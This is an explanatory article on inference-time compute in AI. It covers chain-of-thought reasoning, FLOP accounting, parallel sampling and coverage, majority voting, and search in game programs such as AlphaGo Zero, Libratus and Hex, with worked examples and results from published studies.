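# Inference-time compute: how sampling, search and longer reasoning improve AI answers, and what they cost

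## What inference compute is and how it is counted

Inference compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. Researchers also call it test-time compute. Training compute is the computation used to set the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the model does.

In 2020, the standard account of how language models improve covered only training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) related a model's error at predicting text to its number of parameters, the amount of training text and the training compute, and found smooth gains from raising all three together. But a trained model often answers better, with no change to its weights, when it uses more compute on a question by writing out its reasoning first, making many attempts, or searching among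 partial solutions. *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* (Raschka, 2025) describes this as trading computing resources for performance, which is possible with any language model. The computation required is roughly proportional to the length of the answer, so an answer twice as long takes about twice as much.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software around the model picks one and adds it to the end of the text. It then runs the model again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

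The software can pick the most probable token at every step, which in principle gives the same answer every time. More often it samples, meaning that it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model gives 60 percent to one way of starting a solution and 25 percent to another, both will turn up over many runs. Every later token depends on the text so far, so a different draw near the start can lead to a different solution and a different final answer, and the same model may get a problem wrong on one run and right on another. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that the usual ways of spending more inference compute all rely on these random draws.

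A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model incorrectly answered 27 when the prompt contained a sample problem with only its final answer. When the sample also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Eight worked samples more than doubled the scores of the largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a standard set of math word problems. The gains were small or negative on single-step problems. Models much below 100 billion parameters did not benefit, and the smaller ones tended to write fluent but illogical chains. Developers later trained models, called reasoning models, to reason at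 length without any samples in the prompt.

### Why more tokens mean more computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every token goes through the same fixed stack of layers. A model that must answer immediately therefore gets one pass through the layers between the end of the question and the first token of its answer, whether the question is "what is 2 + 2" or a long multiplication. If it writes intermediate tokens first, it gets another pass for each of them, and each pass can use the tokens already written.

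This argument also has a mathematical version. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, begin with surprisingly simple problems that a transformer provably cannot solve in general if it answers at once, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, attribute the difficulty to steps that must happen one after another. The number of layers limits how many such steps a transformer can perform without a chain of thought, and writing T tokens raises that limit to T. In their proof, the transformer carries out one operation of a logic circuit per token and writes down the result, which the next operation reads at the first layer and can process through all the layers again.

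What a model can compute depends partly on how many tokens it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the question's length adds very little, while a chain that grows in proportion to the question's length adds a clear new ability, assuming standard conjectures of complexity theory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, notes that a transformer with no limit on its chain can simulate any Turing machine, the textbook model of a general computer.

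These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may not find that setting. Li and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on a serial task of this kind, in which the model must apply a sequence of reshufflings to five items and report where one item ends up. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing among five positions, even though the training had supplied the intermediate results as hints. Models that wrote down the intermediate results learned the task well.

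Extra tokens give a model room to compute, but the model has to put something useful in them. Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The model did about as well as it did with no chain of thought. This fits the circuit picture, since a dot carries no intermediate result forward.

### Counting the operations

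The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb cover most purposes:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Both formulas go back to Kaplan and colleagues. The 2 is there because, for each token, the network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter: it multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. Training does this too, then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows why the backward part takes twice as much compute as the forward part. Each multiplication on the way forward requires two of the same size on the way back, one to work out the change in the parameters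 and one to pass the error signal to the previous layer. Training therefore takes 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter for each token. The research group Epoch AI gives the same formula in its method for estimating the training compute of published models.

"Active" parameters are those that a token passes through, and the count includes only these, in training as well as in use. The word is needed because mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, has 256 experts. "Tokens processed" includes both the question and the answer.

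Take a model with 50 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 10 trillion tokens, and let it write an answer of 20,000 tokens to a short question:

- training: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP
- one answer: 2 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^4) = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

Dividing the training compute by the compute per answer gives about 1.5 billion, the number of such answers that would use as much compute as the whole training run. The number of parameters cancels out in the division, leaving three times the training tokens divided by the tokens in an answer. A model ten times larger trained on the same text would therefore give the same 1.5 billion.

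A user could have the model write a thousand 20,000-token answers to a single question and still use less than a millionth of the training compute. But a service that gave 100 million answers of that length a day would use as much compute in 15 days as the training run did.

### What the rule leaves out

The 2 × parameters rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens. The model compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so the compute per token rises as the text grows, and the total for attention grows with the square of the length. Kaplan and colleagues had this term in their formula but reasonably dropped it, because they mostly worked with texts of 1,024 tokens. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the model, the count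 of numbers it uses to represent each token. For a large model with a width of about 8,000, attention takes more compute than everything else beyond about 64,000 tokens. By the same formula, the last token of the 20,000-token answer above would take roughly 30 percent more compute than the rule gives, which is tolerable for a rough estimate. At 100,000 tokens, the last token would take more than twice the compute the rule gives.

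A more serious omission is memory traffic. To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, along with stored intermediate results for every earlier token (the KV cache), and it does relatively little arithmetic with this data. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) explain that reading a prompt is mostly limited by arithmetic, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once, whereas writing is limited by memory. From 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) goes further, arguing that for long reasoning, the cost of writing comes from moving data rather than from arithmetic.

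According to Epoch AI's analysis, mixture-of-experts models are less efficient to run than ordinary models with the same number of active parameters. So a FLOP count is a fair way to compare how much computation two methods use, but a poor guide to how long they take or what they cost in dollars.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Serial scaling puts extra compute for a question into one longer line of work, while parallel scaling puts it into several separate attempts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) distinguishes them by whether later computations depend on earlier ones.

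One chain of 20,000 tokens and ten chains of 2,000 tokens use the same amount of compute under the rule of thumb, apart from reading the question. The ten short chains can finish much sooner because they can run side by side, while the tokens within a chain must be generated one after another. At 50 tokens a second per chain, the long chain takes 400 seconds and the ten short ones take 40, if there are enough chips to run them all at once. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) therefore measures the waiting time of parallel work by the number of tokens on the longest thread. *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a study of reasoning models on small local processors, finds parallel attempts particularly attractive when hardware would otherwise be idle.

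Parallel attempts are also more efficient in two ways that are not included in the FLOP rule. Short chains need less compute for attention, and a chip that generates several chains together can fetch the parameters once for all of them, which eases the memory bottleneck.

However, ten chains of 2,000 tokens contain only 2,000 consecutive steps each, so none of them can solve a problem that needs 20,000 steps in order. In a long chain, the model can also correct an earlier mistake, but it may just as easily build on that mistake for the rest of the chain. Separate attempts may at least go wrong in different places.

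Many systems combine the two. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 16 threads on each programming problem, and each thread could check and revise its solution for up to 16 rounds. This used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. By the rule of thumb, their 36-billion-parameter model needed about 5.5 × 10^17 FLOP per problem, as much as about 270 of the long answers in the example above.

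### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

Generating ten answers is of little use if nobody can tell which one is right. A verifier is anything that judges an answer, such as a unit test that runs a program on known inputs, a proof checker, or a model that scores answers. For some problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. For example, two large factors of a number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them. Other tasks, such as writing an essay, have no such check.

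Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, separate the two abilities with a simple identity. When a system submits one of its own candidate answers,

P(correct submission) = P(at least one candidate is correct) × P(correct submission, given that one is correct)

The first factor is coverage, and Yang and colleagues call the second conversion. They had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 competition problems. Each model then read its own three programs for a problem and chose one to submit. One of the models, GLM-5, wrote at least one correct program for 88 problems, so its coverage was 0.88. It submitted a correct program for 55 of those 88, so its conversion was 0.625.

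GLM-5 lost 27 of the 33 cases because it returned no usable choice, rather than because it judged the programs poorly. Submitting the first available program whenever that happened would have raised its total of correct submissions to 78, with no new computation. Picking the program that passed the most sample tests printed with the problem would have raised it to 87. Across all five models, the original procedure gave 376 correct submissions out of 500, and choosing by sample tests gave 453. A correct program existed in 457 cases. Removing the model as judge also made the procedure 12 to 49 percent cheaper.

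On mathematics problems, which come with no sample tests, models lost correct answers by choosing wrong ones instead. Another model, Qwen3-Next, had a correct answer among its three candidates for 38 of 60 problems but submitted a correct answer for only 30, choosing a wrong candidate for the other eight. Across the five models, a model judge picked a correct answer from 186 of 292 sets of candidates and a majority vote did so from 182, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

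### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of inference compute usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 takes up as much room as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. A straight line on such a chart has the form

accuracy = a + b × log10(compute)

and it means that every tenfold increase in compute buys the same b points. Suppose a model scores 40 percent with 1,000 tokens, 50 percent with 10,000 and 60 percent with 100,000. The line looks like steady progress, but the first ten points cost 9,000 extra tokens and the next ten cost 90,000. Doubling the budget at any point on the line buys about three points. No such line can go on forever, since accuracy stops at 100 percent.

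The vertical distance between two parallel lines also converts into a multiple of compute. If the slope is ten points per tenfold increase, a method that scores five points higher at every budget matches what the other method would score with about 3.2 times the compute. Some charts, including those of Kaplan and colleagues, use logarithmic scales on both axes and plot error instead of accuracy. A straight line on such a chart means that multiplying the input by a given factor always cuts the error by the same fraction. In Kaplan and colleagues' data, doubling the number of parameters cut the error by 5%.

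Points on a plot of accuracy against compute can also differ in more than compute. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on 456 programming problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens. But their points are successive versions of a model during training, when it was both getting better at the problems and writing more. They present the line as a regularity of their own setup, not a law, and it does not show how much a single finished version would gain from writing ten times as much.

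## Search in game-playing programs, 1997 to 2021

Game-playing programs had been using extra inference compute for decades when Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws for training in 2020. Researchers had measured how much stronger a trained program becomes when it searches before each move, and in 2021 one of them measured how much training this search can replace.

### Looking ahead in chess

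In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used look-ahead search to defeat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This kind of program works through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. There are too many possibilities to follow every line to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. Deep Blue's evaluation function was a formula built on human chess knowledge. The program then works backward from those scores, assuming that each side picks its best move.

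Suppose move A allows two replies, leading to positions scored +3 and −5, while the replies to move B lead to +1 and 0. The opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −5, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, and the program plays B. Searching deeper can change the choice, because a formula that scores a position wrongly may still score the positions that follow from it correctly. A faster machine can search deeper in the same time, so it can play better chess with the same formula.

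### Monte Carlo tree search

This method worked poorly for Go. The board has 361 points, so there are far more moves to consider than in chess, and nobody managed to write a formula that judged Go positions well. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, can work without one. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes the basic form, in which the program plays the game out to the end with random moves and records who won. It does this thousands of times, using more of the simulated games to test moves that have done well so far.

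AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, added neural networks to the search and in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Its successor AlphaGo Zero has a simpler search, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017. A single network looks at a position and gives two outputs: a prior probability for each move, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The network's value replaces the random games. Each simulation has four steps:

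1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each point until the path reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: add branches there for the legal moves.
3. Evaluation: run the network once on that position to get its value and the priors of the new branches.
4. Backup: go back up the path, adding one to the visit count of each move on it and updating the move's average value.

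The score that guides selection is

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, P is its prior, and N is its visit count. "Total visits" adds up the counts of all the moves available at that point, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. With c = 1 and 100 visits so far, three moves might stand like this:

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
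|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 79 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.150 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.533 |

The bonus for B is 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.15. A has the better average, but the search selects B because it has tried B much less often. If the new position turns out to be worth −0.15, B's average drops to 0.42 and its bonus to 0.144. A now has the highest score and gets the next simulation. The bonuses shrink as visits accumulate, so the search can move away from the network's first guess. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits.

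### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament with five seconds of computation per move. They also entered AlphaGo Zero's network without any search, so it played the move with the highest prior probability. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75 percent of their games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
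| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating with no change to the network's weights. The Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program, though nobody can check a gap that large by direct play. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts the full program's rating of 5,185 more than 1,500 points above the best human players. The network alone would then be several hundred points below them, so AlphaGo Zero was superhuman only when it searched.

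### Training a network on its own search

Even the bare network's 3,055 points owed a lot to search. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. For every position it stored the share of visits that each move had received (π) and, once the game was over, the winner (z, which is +1 or −1). Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

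plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's value v toward the actual result, and the second pulls its priors p toward the choices of the search. The search usually chose better moves than the network's first guess, so the network improved by imitating it. The better network then made the next search stronger. A new version took over the self-play only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best version so far.

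Starting from random play, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat it 100–0 in a match. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. The version rated 5,185 used a larger network and trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

Anthony and colleagues independently developed the same idea and called it expert iteration. A fast network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a slow search, the expert. The network then guides the next round of search. The researchers tried the method on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board.

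In their experiments, a network trained to imitate a plain search of 10,000 simulations per move won 87 of 162 games against that search, without doing any searching itself. Training the network on how often the search visited each move, as was done for AlphaGo Zero, made it about 50 Elo points stronger than training it only on the move chosen.

They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided version won 97 percent of its games against the plain one. Running the network made each simulation take twice as long, but using that time to run more plain simulations would have helped much less. With twice as many simulations, the plain search won only 56 percent of its games against the original version. After further rounds of training, the final program won 59 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, an earlier computer champion, even when MoHex had ten times as many simulations.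 Developers later used expert iteration to train language models.

### Poker and the value of 20 seconds

Ordinary look-ahead does not work when cards are hidden. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any result involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40 percent of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent. A program that looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent plays this mix will find that all three choices are worth 0. These equal values give it no basis for choosing the right mix over playing rock every time, which any opponent would soon exploit. A poker search therefore has to allow for opponents who adapt.

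Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built the poker program Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. It started from a blueprint, a strategy computed in advance for a simplified game that treats similar hands as one. During play, it recomputed its strategy for the rest of the hand in finer detail. In 2017 it beat top professionals by 147 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand. Two years earlier, the university's previous program, Claudico, had lost to professionals by 91 thousandths, according to the slides of Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*. Too much changed between the two programs to attribute the improvement to search alone.

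A cleaner test comes from Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. They used shortened poker games in which they could calculate exploitability, meaning how much more a strategy loses to an ideal opponent than perfect play would. In one of these games, the results in thousandths of a big blind per hand were:

| Groups of hands in the blueprint | Blueprint alone | With search |
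|---|---|---|
| 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.2 |
| 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

The crudest blueprint with search did much better than a blueprint a hundred times as detailed without it. But search can also do harm. In another of the games, a simpler search method that assumed the opponent had been following the blueprint raised exploitability from 41 to 397 when used with the most detailed blueprint.

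Brown has put the value of search far higher, telling a conference audience that letting Libratus think for 20 seconds was like making the model 100,000 times larger, as VentureBeat reported. The table covers only a hundredfold range in the number of groups, over which exploitability without search roughly halves. If that trend continued, a blueprint without search would need between 100,000 and 200,000 times as many groups to match the crudest blueprint with search, which is close to Brown's figure. But that would mean tens of millions of groups, and the game has only about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets at that stage. The trend would have to break before then, because a blueprint with no grouping can't be refined further. Brown's figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude for poker.

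Search also let programs play well with far less training. Brown and colleagues built Modicum with 700 processor-core hours of preparation and matched it against Baby Tartanian8, a former computer champion that had used about 2 million core hours and did no searching during play. Modicum lost by 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it played from its blueprint alone. With search, it won by 6 thousandths, give or take 5, and took an average of 20 seconds per hand on a four-core processor. Pluribus, a 2019 program that beat professionals at six-player poker, used a similar depth-limited search, and *Upping the Ante* describes how little computing it used as no less impressive than its winnings.

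### Exchanging training for search in Hex

None of these studies gave a general rule for how much search can replace a given amount of training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, which Jones chose because the game's difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. The snapshots played some 700 million games against one another. Jones used an existing program that plays perfectly on these boards as a fixed reference point.

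On every board, the best strength achievable with a given amount of training compute followed the same smooth curve. It stayed near random play up to a threshold, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute until it reached perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time, which is also how often someone who draws twice as many random numbers as an opponent will hold the highest one. Jones suggested that a Hex player might in effect draw strategies from a pool, with the number of draws proportional to its compute, but treated the match as a coincidence pending evidence from other games. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), later work found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

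Until then, every search had covered 64 positions per move. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, suggested varying that number, so Jones kept the trained networks fixed and searched from 1 to 512 positions per move. Larger searches made the same network substantially stronger, until the gains leveled off. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that a player with ten times as much training compute could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search compute.

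At that rate, a player that searches 150 positions per move is about as strong as one with ten times the training that searches 10. Which one uses less compute in total depends on how many moves they will play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyzed some of Jones's data, gives a figure of about 4.1 million FLOP per position for one of the networks. If its original training took 10^15 FLOP, the extra training would take 9 × 10^15 FLOP and save about 580 million per move, so it would reduce total compute only after some 16 million moves.

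Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions. Jones measured the rate at which one replaces the other only for small networks on a single board size, and there is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere.

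### What language lacked

These programs all had the exact rules of their games, so they could compute the position after any sequence of moves. Go offers at most 362 choices per turn, including a pass, and AlphaGo Zero's games lasted at most 722 moves. The rules then determined the winner, which made them a perfect verifier. Self-play also had a clear goal. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown explains that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. He says that kind of strategy is no longer useful outside such games.

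A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, often for thousands of steps, and no set of rules can score a half-written proof or decide which of two essays is better. Tree search over text would need another way to evaluate the options. In Imbue's interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (February 2023), Brown called the methods used in poker and Go "relatively domain specific" and said that language models still used a fixed amount of compute for inference. He called how to improve them with more compute "a big open question".

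## Sampling many answers and voting among them, from 2021

In 2021, people usually asked a language model once and took the answer. Programming was a natural place to try sampling many answers, because unit tests can check whether a program works. In July 2021, OpenAI described Codex, a GPT model that it had trained further on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested it on HumanEval, 164 hand-written problems each requiring a short Python function. The largest Codex, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one program passed all the tests for 70.2 percent of the problems.

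### Coverage and how to estimate it

The second figure is the model's coverage with 100 attempts. Papers on code usually call coverage with k attempts pass@k. Measuring it by making k attempts at each problem and counting the problems solved at least once gives a noisy result. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, for example, a batch of 100 may or may not contain a success.

Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random set of k attempts out of the n would include at least one of them:

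pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. If a model makes five attempts and two are correct, three of the ten possible pairs contain only wrong attempts, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Coverage is the average of pass@k over all problems.

The shortcut of computing 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 from the observed success rate, 2/5, underestimates coverage on average. For example, if a model solves a problem half the time and n = k = 2, the true coverage is 0.75. The model gets zero, one or two attempts right with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For these three outcomes, the formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to 0.75, while the shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages to 0.625.

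Varied answers improve coverage because only one of them has to be correct. Temperature is a setting that controls how often sampling departs from the most probable token, and higher values give more varied answers. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts.

To benefit from coverage, a system also needs a way to pick out the correct attempt. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5 percent with 100 attempts when the unit tests identified a correct program. When the selected program was instead the one with the highest average token log-probability, the score was only 44.5 percent.

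### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Three years later, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on a much larger scale in *Large Language Monkeys*. They used GSM8K, the harder math problems in MATH, formal proofs, competitive programming problems (CodeContests) and SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to fix real software issues. They made up to 10,000 attempts per problem, or 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a whole session of browsing and editing code.

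| Task | Model | Attempts | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |

At the time, the best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite solved 43 percent by combining two much stronger models. These models are now long out of date, but how coverage grows is still of interest.

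Pythia's 57 percent on MATH looks too high for a model with 160 million parameters, and lucky guesses could explain much of it, because a correct final answer counts as a success however the model reached it. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers and found more than 90 percent of them sound, but those came from the much larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K. On CodeContests, where guessing is hopeless, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 attempts.

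For most tasks and models, coverage c after k attempts roughly followed

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

with a and b both negative. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27 percent with five attempts, and Brown and colleagues measured 29.6. The fit was poor in places, most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the formal proofs.

### Why the average follows a power law

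When coverage is close to 1, this formula makes the share of unsolved problems roughly proportional to k^b, which is a power law. This is odd because the probability of failing on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, that is 35 percent after 10 attempts and about 0.003 percent after 100.

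In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed on 128 MATH problems that a model's failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts, while its average success across problems improves as a power law. They traced the power law to the spread of difficulty, especially to the problems that a model almost never solves.

For example, suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark's problems. The average of (1 − p)^k is then 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10 percent of the problems unsolved, 99 leave 1 percent and 999 leave 0.1 percent. The easy problems are solved early, so after k attempts most of the unsolved problems have p below about 1/k, and about 1/k of the benchmark's problems have p that low.

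Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, failure falls as k^(−b), with b now positive, exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). An even spread gives b = 1. A smaller b means that more problems lie near zero and progress is slower. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many at b = 1 and 32 times as many at b = 0.2.

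This also gives a cheaper forecast of what a large budget would buy. Rather than extend the coverage curve, one can estimate the distribution of p from a modest number of attempts and calculate coverage from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting the curve directly. It still has to guess the shape of the distribution below the smallest success rate that the sample can detect. A problem with p = 0 looks the same as one with p = 1 in a million until someone makes a great many attempts, and only the second will ever add to coverage. (Whether reinforcement learning raises coverage, or only makes answers already within reach more likely, later became a dispute of its own.)

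### Voting on the final answer

Most math questions come without tests, so the answer has to be chosen another way. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, discarded the reasoning, and chose the final answer by vote, returning the most common one. The method needs no training and no second model.

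One of their questions asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM took the most probable token at every step, it subtracted only the 20 and answered 40. Two of its sampled reasoning chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

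| Model | Benchmark | One answer | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | GSM8K | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| PaLM-540B | AQuA (multiple-choice math) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| PaLM-540B | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| UL2-20B | GSM8K | 4.1% | 7.3% |

Most of the gain came from the first 5 or 10 samples. Accuracy was higher on questions where more of the samples agreed, so the size of the majority gave a rough measure of confidence. The method needs final answers that software can compare, which rules out essays.

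Voting has performed well against more elaborate methods. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling (2025)*, it did better than having a model revise its answer repeatedly, and better than best-of-n, which returns the answer that a verifier scores highest.

### What the vote converges on

Suppose a model gets each of two problems right 40 percent of the time. On the first, it gives four different wrong answers, each 15 percent of the time. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer 50 percent of the time, and the remaining 10 percent is spread among other wrong answers.

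| Samples | Vote correct, scattered errors | Vote correct, one common error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 99.9% | about 14% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | about 0.04% |

With 100 samples, the first problem yields about 40 votes for the correct answer and 15 for each rival, so the correct answer wins easily without a majority. The second yields about 40 votes for the correct answer and 50 for the mistake, so the correct answer wins only by chance, and less often as the number of samples grows. Coverage is the same for both problems and reaches 99.4 percent after ten samples.

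Voting converges on the answer the model gives most often. *Inference Scaling Laws (2024)* proves that the chance of any other outcome shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling (2026)* calls voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common answer. Voting removes errors caused by random sampling but doesn't correct the model's systematic mistakes. If the model's most common answer is right on some problems in a benchmark and wrong on others, accuracy can rise at first and then fall as samples are added, according to earlier work described in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course? (2026)*.

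This happens often on hard questions. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. According to *When Self-Consistency Backfires (2026)*, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 percent of them for one small model and 65.7 percent for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly, which is possible because a question that the model gets right 20 percent of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one where the correct answer leads with 45 percent can gain up to 55.

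### Coverage keeps rising after voting levels off

The first correct sample for a problem raises coverage, but it doesn't change the outcome of the vote if a wrong answer already has hundreds of votes. On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.44 percent with 10,000. They also tested voting and two methods that used a trained scoring model to choose an answer. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that gained most rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. In Yang and colleagues' terms, conversion fell from 49 percent to 42 percent.

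Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analyzed 256 answers from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, reached 88 percent. Voting accuracy leveled off after about 64 samples at 45 percent, the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. The correct answer had an outright majority on only 20 percent of the problems, so more than half of the successful votes depended on the wrong answers being split among several alternatives.

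This made selection the main problem for tasks without an automatic check. By 2024 small, cheap models could produce a correct answer to nearly every problem on some benchmarks, but nobody had a reliable way to identify it. A perfect selector would have more than doubled the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH with no further sampling.

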